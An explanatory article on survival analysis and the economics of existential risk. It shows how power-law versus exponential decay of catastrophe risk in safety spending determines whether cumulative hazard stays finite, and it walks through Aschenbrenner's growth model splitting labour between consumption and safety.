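# Long-run survival when catastrophe risk falls exponentially or as a power of safety spending

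## Hazard rates, survival probability and when a total stays finite

In the economics of catastrophic risk, long-run survival means that a civilization never suffers a catastrophe from which it cannot recover. Human extinction is the standard example, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, also count any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Societies can spend resources on preventing such an event, at the expense of other things people want. If some risk remains every year, long-run survival depends on the sum of the yearly risks over all future time. The civilization has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe if that sum is finite, but catastrophe is eventually certain if it grows without limit.

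Total risk over time depends on how quickly risk falls as safety spending rises, and on how quickly spending grows. Models of catastrophic risk commonly use one of two laws to relate risk to spending. Risk falls by a fixed proportion with each doubling of spending under power-law decay, and with each added unit of spending under exponential decay. The two laws lead to very different conditions for survival, and comparing them requires a few definitions from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last.

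### From yearly risk to the chance of lasting forever

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Let S(t) stand for the probability that civilization reaches date t without a catastrophe. Over a short interval dt, a catastrophe removes the fraction δ(t)dt of whatever survival probability is left:

dS = −δ(t) S(t) dt

Dividing both sides by S turns the left side into the change in the natural logarithm of S, so that d(ln S) = −δ(t) dt. Civilization exists at the start, which means S(0) = 1 and ln S(0) = 0. Adding up the changes from date 0 to date t then gives

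S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral is the sum of the risks that civilization has run up to date t. Let t go to infinity and the integral becomes the cumulative hazard, X, the hazard rate added up over all future time. The long-run survival probability is therefore

S∞ = e^(−X)

A cumulative hazard X of 0.05 leaves a 95% chance of lasting forever, an X of 1 leaves 37%, and an X of 5 leaves 0.7%. The chance is zero if and only if X is infinite. X can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

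Textbooks often assume without discussion that X is infinite, since the event they study is usually death. Rodríguez's *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, gives marriage as an exception. Some people never marry, so the proportion still single falls with age and then levels off above zero. A civilization with a finite X has a survival curve of the same shape.

The same result holds when time is counted in whole years. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) multiplies together the probabilities of surviving each successive year. This infinite product stays above zero when the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year's risk is 100%. Eubanks also defines the "years at risk" as the number of years at the first year's level of danger that would be as dangerous as the entire future. In continuous time this is X divided by today's hazard rate. A civilization with a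 hazard rate of 0.1% a year and an X of 0.05 faces as much danger over its entire future as it would in 50 years at today's level.

### Why a falling hazard can still make catastrophe certain

A constant hazard rate, however small, makes the total hazard X infinite, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a permanent halt to technological progress would doom a civilization that already has dangerous technology, because the hazard would stay at its present level. Eubanks adds that the probability of long-run survival is also zero if the controllable part of the hazard falls steadily but a constant chance of total destruction remains, from a giant comet for instance.

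Taken literally, this rules out surviving forever, since the risk of natural disaster never quite goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deal with this by counting only human-made catastrophes, so long-run survival in their sense means never being destroyed by one, even if a natural disaster eventually ends civilization. They cite an estimate that puts the natural extinction hazard below one in 870,000 a year, so a civilization that avoids destroying itself can still expect a very long future.

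The philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase "existential security" for a place where risk "is low and stays low". Aird (2020), in *What Is Existential Security?*, reads Ord as referring to the total risk across all time. This reading is more plausible because even a constant hazard of one in a million a year, which is low and stays low, makes catastrophe certain eventually. To keep the total risk low, the hazard has to keep falling towards zero.

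Cumulative hazard can grow without limit even when the hazard rate falls towards zero. This happens if the hazard rate is roughly c/t, where c is a constant and t is the number of years elapsed. From year 100 to year 200, the cumulative hazard rises by c × ln 2, or about 0.69c. From year 200 to year 400, the hazard rate is half as high on average but the period is twice as long, so the cumulative hazard rises by 0.69c again. Every further doubling of elapsed time adds the same amount, so the total never stops growing.

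If the hazard behaves like t^(−κ) in calendar time, each doubling of time adds 2^(1−κ) times as much to the total as the doubling before it. The total is therefore finite when κ is greater than 1, because the additions shrink geometrically, and infinite otherwise, because they stay equal (κ = 1) or grow (κ < 1). Integration confirms this, since the area under t^(−κ) from year 1 onward is 1/(κ − 1) for κ above 1 and infinite otherwise. The same test applies to discrete steps instead of years, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology brings its own risk.

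A hazard of 1/(t ln t) falls faster than 1/t, the κ = 1 case, but its total still diverges because the running total grows like ln(ln t). A worked answer in the University of Michigan's *Math 116 Exam 2 Problem 6 Solution* (2003) compares ln(ln t) to the number of digits in the number of digits of t. At 10^100 years, ln(ln t) is only 5.4. If the logarithm is squared, giving a hazard of 1/(t (ln t)²), the total is finite, about 1.44 from year 2 onward. For any hazard with a finite total, one can construct another that falls more slowly and also has a finite total. Among hazards that follow a plain power of time, though, κ = 1 is the dividing line. One case of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, with logarithmic utility, has a hazard that falls exactly like 1/t.

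### Six paths from the same starting hazard

The paths below all start at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose for the present day to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Four of them follow δ = 0.001/(1 + t/50)^κ. When κ = 1, the hazard rate initially falls at 2% a year, the same rate as on the path with a steady 2% decline, but its proportional decline then slows. When κ > 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.05/(κ − 1).

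| Hazard rate in year t | Cumulative hazard X | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 1 million years | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.001 | infinite | 37% | about 10^(−434) | 0 |
| 2% yearly decline, 0.001 × e^(−0.02t) | 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Power of time, κ = 2 | 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Power of time, κ = 1.1 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 61% |
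| Power of time, κ = 1 | infinite | 86% | 61% | 0 |
| Power of time, κ = 0.5 | infinite | 70% | 0.00008% | 0 |

The paths with κ = 1.1 and κ = 1 are hard to tell apart for a very long time. After a thousand years, their survival probabilities differ by only two percentage points, and the hazard rate is 0.0035% a year for κ = 1.1 and 0.0048% for κ = 1. Yet a civilization with κ = 1.1 has a 61% chance of lasting forever, while one with κ = 1 has no chance. This difference comes from risks in the distant future, so no record of past safety could reveal it.

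Any finite period with a finite cumulative hazard affects how large the long-run survival probability is, but not whether it is positive. Suppose that a century at 1% a year comes before each of these paths. It adds 1 to the cumulative hazard and so multiplies every survival probability by 0.37. The κ = 2 civilization's chance of lasting forever drops from 95% to 35%, while the κ = 1 civilization's chance remains zero. Likewise, a century of perfect safety followed by a constant positive hazard still ends in catastrophe. A civilization can therefore have a positive chance of lasting forever that is still very small, such as less than one in a hundred when X is 5.

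A civilization can have no chance of surviving forever and still be likely to survive for a very long time. Under κ = 1, the chance of surviving to year t is (1 + t/50)^(−0.05), which goes to zero but takes 52 million years to fall below one half and is still 43% after a billion years. The average waiting time until the catastrophe is infinite, even though the catastrophe is certain to come. The κ = 1.1 path, after a dangerous opening century at 1% a year, leaves a 22% chance of lasting forever, but the κ = 1 civilization is more likely to be alive at every date for about the next 300 trillion years. Someone who cares about the next million or billion years should therefore look at S(t) at those dates, because the yes-or-no question about X is informative only about the far future.

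### Decay in time and decay in spending

So far the hazard has been a function of time. Economists usually make it a function of safety spending, H, which covers money, goods and forgone consumption devoted to lowering the hazard. The words "exponential" and "power law" describe both kinds of function, so the two are easy to confuse. A hazard that decays exponentially in spending need not decay exponentially in time, and may not decay in time at all. If spending stays constant and nothing else changes, the hazard stays constant under either law, and the probability of surviving forever is zero.

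Depending on how spending grows, a hazard that follows a power law in spending can fall exponentially over time, and one that falls exponentially with spending can follow a power law in time. If the hazard is proportional to H^(−β), with β = 0.5, and spending H grows by 4% a year, the hazard falls at 0.5 × 4% = 2% a year. This is the steady exponential decline in the table, with 95% survival. If the hazard is instead 0.001 × e^(−bH), where H now measures spending above today's level and grows as (2/b) × ln(1 + t/50), the exponential and the logarithm cancel. The hazard is then 0.001/(1 + t/50)², which is the κ = 2 path. Halving that spending at every date gives the κ = 1 path, on which catastrophe is certain. Substitutions of this kind give the general growth conditions.

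Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that keeps N copies of itself in separate places. Each copy has an independent chance μ of destruction per period, and survivors replace any lost copies. The entity dies only if all copies fail in the same period, which has probability μ^N, so the hazard falls exponentially with the number of copies. If the number of copies grows by one each period, the hazards form a geometric series with a finite total, and indefinite survival is possible. Logarithmic growth can also be enough if it is fast enough. For example, if μ is 10%, adding a copy each time the elapsed time grows fivefold makes the hazard fall roughly like t^(−1.43), which gives a finite total. Under the same law, adding a copy only each time the elapsed time grows twentyfold makes the hazard fall roughly like t^(−0.77), so the total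 is infinite and the entity eventually dies.

The result also depends on whether H measures yearly spending or the accumulated stock of safety. Aird points out that some safety work, such as building institutions or understanding the risks better, lowers risk in many later periods. Constant yearly effort could then reduce the risk per century over time, because the stock of safety keeps growing. In that case, H in the decay law should be the stock. A model that used yearly spending instead would predict certain catastrophe from the same budget.

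How the hazard changes over time depends on both safety spending and whatever generates the risk, which may be growing too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a hazard equal to the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls like (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls like (1 + t)^(−1.5), the cumulative hazard X equals 2, and the chance of lasting forever is 14%. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5 with the same safety factor, the hazard still falls every year, but only like (1 + t)^(−0.5), and the chance of lasting forever is zero.

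## The two decay laws under safety budgets that grow at set rates

When the source of the danger keeps growing, safety spending has to lower the hazard faster than that growth raises it. Let G be risk-generating activity, meaning anything that raises the hazard as it grows, such as total consumption or the level of technology. Suppose the hazard is proportional to G^ε, where ε is the elasticity of the hazard with respect to G. This elasticity is the percentage change in the hazard when G rises by one percent. Doubling G doubles the hazard if ε is 1 and raises it by 41% if ε is 0.5.

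With δ0, G0 and H0 for today's values, the two laws for safety spending H are

Power law: δ = δ0 × (G/G0)^ε × (H/H0)^(−β)

Exponential law: δ = δ0 × (G/G0)^ε × e^(−b(H − H0))

Under the power law, one percent more spending lowers the hazard by about β percent, whether the budget is large or small. Under the exponential law, each extra unit of spending lowers the hazard by the same proportion, which b sets. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, an early solo version of his paper with Trammell, uses the power law with consumption as G. In that draft, G and H are totals, not amounts per person, because a danger such as climate change depends on total emissions.

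This section takes the paths of G and H as given and leaves aside how much a planner would choose to spend. Both laws assume that enough spending can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If spending cannot reduce the hazard below some positive level, the total hazard over time is infinite on every path. Numbers without a named source are illustrative calculations from the formulas and do not come from a published model.

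### Power-law decay and the two growth rates

Let G grow at a steady rate g_G and H at a steady rate g_H, both continuously compounded. Growth in G raises the hazard at the rate εg_G, and growth in spending lowers it at the rate βg_H, so

δ(t) = δ0 × e^(−(βg_H − εg_G)t)

If βg_H is greater than εg_G, the hazard falls exponentially over time. Integrating it over the whole future gives

X = δ0 / (βg_H − εg_G)

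The cumulative hazard, X, is therefore today's hazard divided by the rate at which it falls. If βg_H equals εg_G, the hazard stays at today's level, and if βg_H is smaller, the hazard rises. In both cases X is infinite, so catastrophe is certain.

Medical statisticians use the same formula to estimate the share of patients who are cured. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) traces the formula to Cantor and Shuster in 1992. *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes* (2025) uses a version in which the hazard can grow or shrink, and there is a cured share only if the hazard's growth rate is negative.

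Suppose today's hazard is 0.1% a year, safety spending grows at 3% a year, and G grows at 2% with ε = 1. If β = 1, the hazard falls at 1% a year, X is 0.1, and the long-run survival probability is 90%. If β = 0.7, the hazard falls at only 0.1% a year, X is 1, and the probability is 37%. If β = 2/3, the effect of growth in G cancels the effect of growth in safety spending, so the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever and the probability is zero.

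The last two cases look almost the same for a long time. The chance of surviving a century is 91% with β = 0.7 and 90% with β = 2/3, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 53% and 37%, respectively. Determining which side of the threshold a civilization is on would require knowing β to within a few percent, as well as both growth rates far into the future.

Under a power law, the size of the budget does not determine whether long-run survival is possible. Doubling spending at every date multiplies the hazard by 2^(−β) at every date, so an infinite total hazard stays infinite. In the example, doubling raises the survival probability from 37% to 54% if β = 0.7, but leaves it at zero if β = 2/3. Raising the growth rate of spending from 3% to 3.5% a year instead raises the probability to 80% if β = 0.7 and to 74% if β = 2/3. But the sacrifice becomes large over time, since after 500 years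 the budget is 12 times as large as it would be with 3% growth.

If a society devotes a fixed share of its economy to safety, and G grows at the same rate as the economy, then g_H equals g_G and the condition reduces to β > ε. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft derives this for an economy where fixed fractions of workers and scientists work on safety. Total consumption and total safety spending both grow at g + n, where g is growth per person and n is population growth, so the hazard grows at (ε − β)(g + n). Aschenbrenner says ε − β measures "the fragility of the world". The economy's growth rate then affects the probability of survival, but not whether survival is possible. With β − ε = 0.1 and a starting hazard of 0.1%, economic growth of 2% a year gives a 61% chance of surviving forever, and growth of 0.5% gives 14%.

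The condition is stricter if growth slows over time. If G grows as t^n and H as t^m, the hazard scales as t^(−(βm − εn)), so X is finite only if βm − εn > 1. With exponential growth, the corresponding difference only has to exceed zero. When spending and risk-generating activity grow equally fast, the condition becomes (β − ε)m > 1, so β > ε is no longer enough. If β is 1 and ε is 0.5, for example, both have to grow faster than t². Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a similar threshold when a planner chooses the spending, and conclude that slow growth can make catastrophe inevitable.

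The case m = 1 matters when H is an accumulated stock of safety work, because constant yearly effort makes it grow linearly. Under a power law with flat G, linear growth is enough only if β is greater than 1. If G grows exponentially under the same law, no stock or budget that grows as a power of time is enough.

### Exponential decay and slower growth in spending

Under the exponential law, the elasticity of the hazard with respect to spending is bH, which rises with spending. The hazard falls whenever bH times the growth rate of spending exceeds εg_G. If spending grows exponentially, bH eventually exceeds any fixed threshold, so X is finite for any positive b and any constant growth rate of G.

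Suppose that doubling today's safety budget would cut the hazard by about 10%, so bH0 is 0.1. With the earlier growth rates of 3% for spending and 2% for G, and ε = 1, the hazard first rises from 0.1% a year to a peak of 0.2% a year after 63 years. By then the budget is 6.7 times today's and the elasticity has reached 2/3, the value that β had to exceed under the power law. After that the hazard falls faster and faster. X is 0.18, which gives an 84% chance of lasting forever.

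A power law with β = 0.1 has the same elasticity today as the exponential law, so a slightly larger budget has the same effect under both. But under the power law the hazard rises 1.7% a year forever. After 50 years the hazard is 0.19% under the exponential law and 0.23% under the power law. After 100 years it is 0.11% and 0.55%. The chance of surviving 200 years is 84% under the exponential law and 18% under the power law, and under the power law the chance of survival falls to zero in the long run. Even an exact estimate of what safety spending achieves at today's budget is therefore not enough to determine whether long-run survival is possible.

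Under the exponential law, linear growth in safety spending can keep X finite. If spending rises by a fixed amount h each year, the hazard changes at the constant rate εg_G − bh, so X is finite if bh exceeds εg_G, and equals δ0/(bh − εg_G). With εg_G at 2% a year, each year's budget increase must lower the hazard by more than 2%. If it lowers the hazard by 3%, X is 0.1 and the survival probability is 90%.

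This is the same hazard path as under the power law with β = 1 and spending growing at 3% a year, but the required budgets differ. After 100 years, the power law requires 20 times today's budget, while the exponential law, with bH0 still at 0.1, requires 31 times. After 500 years, the power law requires 3.3 million times today's budget, but the exponential law requires only 151 times.

Eubanks works through a linear case with copies of data on hard drives. Each drive has a 50% chance of surviving any given year, and the owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail. The data have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. Nearly all the danger comes early, when there are few copies, and the data have only a 33% chance of surviving the first three years.

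*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI development and also has linear growth in this sense. Its counterpart to H is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows at a constant rate if a fixed share of research goes to safety and the productivity of safety research stays the same. In one example, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of AI capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. The model covers a limited takeoff period, but if safety knowledge kept growing at that pace forever, the total hazard would be finite unless rising capability multiplied the hazard by 2.8 or more each year.

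If capability stopped rising instead, the total remaining hazard would equal about one year of hazard at its level on the day of the halt. A permanent halt therefore need not doom civilization if safety knowledge keeps accumulating, whereas it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument.

When G is flat, even logarithmic growth in spending can be enough under the exponential law. If H grows as c × ln t, the hazard follows t^(−bc), and X is finite only if bc is greater than 1. For Sandberg and Armstrong's backup copies, this means adding copies faster than one each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of 1/μ, where μ is each copy's chance of destruction per period. If μ is 10%, that factor is ten. If G grows as t^n, bc has to exceed 1 + εn, and if G grows exponentially, no logarithmic growth in spending is enough. Constant spending fails under both laws unless G shrinks.

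### The minimum spending that permits survival

One can also start from a hazard path and work out how much spending it requires. Take the path δ = δ0/(1 + t/50)^κ again, with κ greater than 1. Solving each law for H gives

Power law: H/H0 = (G/G0)^(ε/β) × (1 + t/50)^(κ/β)

Exponential law: H − H0 = (1/b) × (ε ln(G/G0) + κ ln(1 + t/50))

Spending grows most slowly when κ is barely above 1, but there is no slowest path. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that one can always delay the growth in copies by another period, though this reduces the chance of survival by a finite amount.

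If G is flat, spending must grow as a power of time under the power law, but only logarithmically under the exponential law. If G grows exponentially, spending must grow exponentially under the power law, and linearly plus a logarithmic term under the exponential law. The table gives the condition for a finite X in each case. A flat G corresponds to n = 0, and the constants h, c, m and g_H are all positive.

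| Safety spending H | Power law, G grows as t^n | Power law, G grows at rate g_G | Exponential law, G grows as t^n | Exponential law, G grows at rate g_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Logarithmic, c × ln t | Never | Never | bc − εn > 1 | Never |
| Linear, h per year | β − εn > 1 | Never | Always | bh > εg_G |
| Power of time, t^m | βm − εn > 1 | Never | Always | Always if m > 1, never if m < 1 |
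| Exponential, at rate g_H | Always | βg_H > εg_G | Always | Always |
| Spending that makes the hazard fall like 1/t, which is just too slow | t^((1 + εn)/β) | e^(εg_G t/β) × t^(1/β) | ((1 + εn)/b) × ln t | (εg_G t + ln t)/b |

The last row matters for the borderline case in the earlier example, with β = 2/3, where spending that grew at exactly 3% a year left no chance of lasting forever. Multiplying that spending by (1 + t/50)³ puts the hazard on the κ = 2 path, which gives a 95% chance of lasting forever. The larger budget's growth rate starts at 9% a year and falls towards 3%. The condition βg_H > εg_G is therefore exact for steady exponential growth, but a path whose growth rate only approaches the threshold from above may still be enough.

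Whether a society can afford the required path depends on its output. Suppose output and G both grow at 2% a year, ε is 1, safety takes 0.1% of output today, and the society aims for the κ = 2 path.

Under the exponential law with bH0 = 0.1, the share of output required for safety rises to about 0.9% after 40 years, then falls to 0.13% after 200 years and below 0.001% after 500. The share falls even though safety spending keeps growing, because output grows much faster.

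Under the power law, the required share of output depends on β. With β = 2, it peaks at 0.12% after 50 years and then falls toward zero. With β = 1, it grows as (1 + t/50)² and passes 100% after about 1,500 years. With β = 0.5, it reaches 60% after a century and passes 100% after 111 years. Setting κ close to 1 allows much more risk but delays that point only to about year 190.

The share has to grow without limit whenever β ≤ ε. But once it can rise no further, safety spending grows no faster than output, and the hazard stays constant or rises. A society in this position can survive in the long run only if it stops G from growing as fast as output.

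Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a parallel result from a slightly different power law. In their December 2024 version, the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of potential consumption that people keep rather than spend on safety. Actual consumption C equals A × x, so the hazard is proportional to A^(α−β) × C^β. If consumption stays constant, advancing technology lowers the hazard only if β is greater than α. Otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which they call "the destruction of civilization by other means".

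The small budgets that suffice under the exponential law also depend on safeguards failing independently. Sandberg and Armstrong consider backup copies that share some of their risks. If a fixed fraction of the copies always fail together, the required number goes up by a constant factor, and logarithmic growth is still enough. If it takes N² copies to match the protection of N independent ones, the number must grow as the square of a logarithm. If it takes exponentially many, the number must grow as a power of time. The exponential law then becomes a power law, because the hazard with M copies is μ^(ln M), which equals M^(−ln(1/μ)).

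### Faster technology on a fixed safety path

A safety path that is enough for survival at one rate of technological growth may not be enough at a faster one. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is A × x, where technology A grows as (1 + t)^k and the safety factor x follows the fixed path (1 + t)^(−2). In the table's notation, βm is 2 and εn is k, so survival is possible only if k is less than 1, and X is then 1/(1 − k).

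Raising k from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes long-run survival impossible. The chance of lasting forever falls sharply well before k reaches 1, from 37% when k = 0 (X = 1) to 0.005% when k = 0.9 (X = 10). These chances are low partly because the hazard starts at 1 per unit of time. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% a year and follows 0.001 × (1 + t/50)^(k−2), the chance is 90% when k = 0.5 and 61% when k = 0.9, but still zero when k is 1 or more.

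The result depends on technology speeding up while safety spending does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard lowers the cumulative hazard when it is finite, because civilization spends less time at each dangerous stage. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

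Their example also illustrates this if the safety factor depends only on the level of technology. When k is 0.5, x equals A^(−4). If technology then grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, and this relation still holds, the safety factor falls as (1 + t)^(−6) and the hazard as (1 + t)^(−4.5). The cumulative hazard drops from 2 to 0.29, so the chance of lasting forever rises from 14% to 75% instead of falling to zero.

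## Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of research split between consumption and safety

The growth conditions so far take the safety budget as given. Leopold Aschenbrenner built the first growth model in which a society splits both its workers and its researchers between consumption and safety, and that split helps determine whether the society can survive. He presented it, with proofs and simulations, in a September 2019 draft that Trammell supervised and later authors cite as 2020.

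The hazard rate follows the same power law as before, with consumption as the risk-generating activity:

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ̄ is a constant, C is total consumption output and H is total safety output. Safety output consists of goods and services that lower the risk, such as pollution control, non-proliferation treaties and laboratory containment.

### Workers, scientists and population growth

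Everyone is either a worker or a scientist, in either the consumption sector or the safety sector. Workers produce goods, and scientists improve the technology that workers use. With A for consumption technology, B for safety technology, and L_C and L_H for the workers in each sector, output is

C = A^α × L_C and H = B^α × L_H

Technology improves at a pace that depends on the number of scientists in the sector, S_A or S_B, and on the technology already there:

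dA/dt = S_A^λ × A^φ and dB/dt = S_B^λ × B^φ

The exponent λ is at most 1, so doubling the number of scientists at most doubles the pace of discovery. The exponent φ is below 1, which means a constant number of scientists cannot keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

Steady growth in A and in output per person therefore depends on population growth. The growth rate of A equals S_A^λ / A^(1−φ), which stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate. If the number of scientists grows with the population at rate n, A must grow at λn/(1−φ), and output per person grows at g = αλn/(1−φ). The ratio R = αλ/(1−φ) is the percentage growth in output per person that one percent of population growth produces. Aschenbrenner takes 0.5 to 2 as a plausible range for R, from the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer.

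If fixed fractions of workers and scientists work on safety, the hazard changes at a rate of (ε − β)(g + n), as in the earlier fixed-share case. The draft's main simulation uses ε = 0.4, β = 0.3, n = 1% and values that make R equal to 1.8. With fixed fractions, the hazard would then rise by 0.28% a year and double about every 250 years.

### How moving labour into safety can rescue survival

Aschenbrenner then lets a planner choose the fractions. The planner maximizes the expected lifetime utility of a representative person who discounts the future at a positive rate ρ. Utility depends on consumption per person, c, with curvature γ, so the value of a year of life, measured in years of current consumption, is

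ũ = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ)

where ū is a constant. If γ is greater than 1, this value rises without limit as people get richer. Extra consumption means less and less to them, while staying alive to enjoy what they have means more.

The planner's ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is βδṽ / (1 − εδṽ), where ṽ is the discounted value of civilization's future relative to current consumption. The numerator is the value of more safety output, and the denominator is the value of more consumption minus the danger it adds. As ṽ rises, δṽ approaches 1/ε, where extra consumption would do as much harm as good. Both the denominator and the consumption sector's share of labour then shrink towards zero.

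Because δṽ levels off, the hazard must eventually fall as fast as ṽ rises, which is at (γ − 1)g_c, where g_c is growth in consumption per person. With nearly everyone working on safety, total safety output grows at g + n and total consumption at g_c + n. The hazard law then requires

ε(g_c + n) − β(g + n) = −(γ − 1)g_c

and so

g_c = (βg − (ε − β)n) / (γ + ε − 1)

With the simulation's γ of 1.5, consumption per person eventually grows at 0.49% a year and the hazard falls at 0.24% a year. If the same society kept the split between consumption and safety fixed, its hazard would rise forever. The decline in hazard doesn't require special concern for distant generations, since it occurs at any positive discount rate.

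This example requires a drastic change in what people do. The fraction of workers producing consumption goods halves about every 150 years, although better technology still makes people richer. Snodin, who wrote a commentary on the draft with Holness-Tofts and input from Trammell, considers the objection that a society made up almost entirely of safety workers is implausible. He replies that advanced technology might produce goods so dangerous that most people would have to monitor their use.

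If γ is below 1, the value of life stops rising relative to consumption. Labour still moves into safety when ε exceeds β, but only fast enough to hold the hazard at a positive constant, so catastrophe is certain. The draft mistakenly reverses two signs in its formula for the value of life, so its expression for this constant is unreliable, but the conclusion still holds. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/ln(c). Since c grows exponentially, the hazard falls as 1/t, and its total over time still diverges.

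### When even full effort on safety is too little

The formula for g_c turns negative when (ε − β)n is greater than βg. Population growth then raises the hazard faster than safety research can lower it, even if nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays flat. Dividing by βn gives the draft's exact condition for what it writes as ε ≫ β:

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

Equivalently, ε/β is greater than 1 + R. This limit is between 1.5 and 3 for R between 0.5 and 2, so ε can be "far above" β without being many times larger. A society beyond the limit could contain the hazard only by letting consumption per person fall towards zero, until life was worse than death.

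The table lists the draft's regions under Holness-Tofts's names. Large γ means above 1 in the fragile world and above 1 + (β − ε)(1 + 1/R) in the robust world. The robust world's threshold only determines whether labour moves towards safety or towards consumption.

| Allocation of labour | Robust: ε < β | Fragile: ε > β, but (ε − β)/β < R | Hyper-fragile: (ε − β)/β > R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fractions | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard grows without limit, no survival | Hazard grows without limit, no survival |
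| Planner's choice, small γ | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard settles at a positive level (zero if γ = 1), no survival | No sustainable growth path, no survival |
| Planner's choice, large γ | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | No sustainable growth path, no survival |

In the borderline case ε = β, survival is possible only if a planner chooses the fractions and γ is greater than 1. If (ε − β)/β equals R, consumption per person and the hazard both level off, and catastrophe is certain.

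Aschenbrenner's equations imply that halting population growth could allow long-run survival in the hyper-fragile world, although he argues that the relief would be only temporary because safety technology would stop growing. With a constant number of safety scientists, safety technology B still grows as t^(1/(1−φ)), so with flat consumption the hazard falls as t^(−αβ/(1−φ)). The total hazard over time is finite if αβ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. With the simulation's α = 1, φ = 5/6 and β = 0.3, this exponent is 1.8, so survival would be possible even with ε at 0.9, which is in the hyper-fragile region.

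The hyper-fragile result also depends on the source of growth. Snodin reports that Trammell analyzed a variant with a fixed population and productivity that grows by itself. In this variant, catastrophe was no longer inevitable for ε ≫ β if γ was not too small, though Snodin calls the finding provisional.

### How little evidence fixes ε and β

The draft infers from history that ε is greater than β. World output and technological danger have both grown manyfold over the past century, while the share of output spent on safety does not seem to have fallen. Under the assumed hazard law, this could happen only if ε exceeds β. But Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and his evidence that risk has risen is largely the appearance of new dangers such as nuclear weapons.

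If safety effort has grown faster than consumption, as Aschenbrenner suspects, rising risk points towards the hyper-fragile world. The hazard can rise only if ε/β exceeds the growth rate of safety output divided by that of consumption. Suppose consumption grew at 3% a year and safety output at 6%. Rising risk would then mean that ε is more than twice β, which would make the world hyper-fragile for any R up to 1. Aschenbrenner calls the hyper-fragile case "surprisingly possible", since with R at 0.5 an ε of 1/2 and a β below 1/3 would be enough. He sets it aside partly because long-run survival would then be impossible whatever anyone did.

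The law also fits the distant past badly. Aschenbrenner puts safety effort a century or two ago at roughly zero, but H^(−β) goes to infinity as H goes to zero, so the formula would give those societies an enormous hazard.

Snodin objects that the result depends on two parameters, ε and β, which have little evidence behind them and may not be constant. Today's safety technologies could be weak and later ones strong, so that ε is far above β now and below it later. Someone who measured both parameters perfectly today would then wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. A society might also deliberately lower ε by switching to safer consumption goods. Snodin concludes that the draft should only slightly shift an undecided reader's beliefs about the regions.

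It may not be feasible to measure ε − β better. Holness-Tofts, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, points out that this would need historical data on the consumption sector, the safety sector and the chance of a human-made existential catastrophe. He thinks data on the safety sector would be very hard to get, and data on the chance of catastrophe close to impossible. Snodin does think one part of the argument is robust, namely that richer people have more reason to give up consumption for safety. That alone does not show that they will move labour fast enough to make X finite.

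### The simulated rise and fall of the hazard

For the fragile world with γ above 1, Aschenbrenner simulated the path from the past through the present to the long run. He set ρ at 2% and chose the free parameters so that one simulated year roughly matches today. In that year, a year of life is worth about four times annual consumption per person, consumption per person grows at about 1%, around 95% of workers produce consumption goods, and the hazard rate is about 0.1%.

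The hazard starts low, rises past today's level and eventually falls exponentially. As people get richer, labour moves into safety, workers first and scientists later, but for a long time the economy's growing scale raises the hazard by more than this shift lowers it. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that grows and then shrinks as countries get richer. The curve takes hundreds or even thousands of years, and the few centuries around the present would probably show only rising risk, so it is hard to tell from the available record whether the hazard will eventually fall.

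In this simulation, civilization's chance of long-run survival from the present is 19.3%. The cumulative hazard is about 1.65, equal to 1,650 years at today's rate. The chance of survival depends heavily on the assumption that today's hazard is 0.1% per year. Halving the hazard at every date would raise the chance to 44%, and doubling it would lower the chance to 4%.

Aschenbrenner also simulated faster growth by raising population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years around the present. The hazard rises at first, and an observer hundreds of years later would still see only that growth had increased the risk. But people become rich enough to demand safety sooner, so the hazard turns down earlier and long-run survival rises to 20.8%. A temporary boom, in which population grows at 2% for 40 years and then not at all for 40, instead lowers survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because it adds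 danger without a lasting gain in wealth. The numerical method matches the paths before the change only approximately, so such a small difference should be treated with caution.

Greater patience would also increase the demand for safety. At γ = 1.5, doubling consumption raises concern for survival about as much as cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1.41%. At γ = 4, the discount rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.25% to match the effect of doubling consumption.

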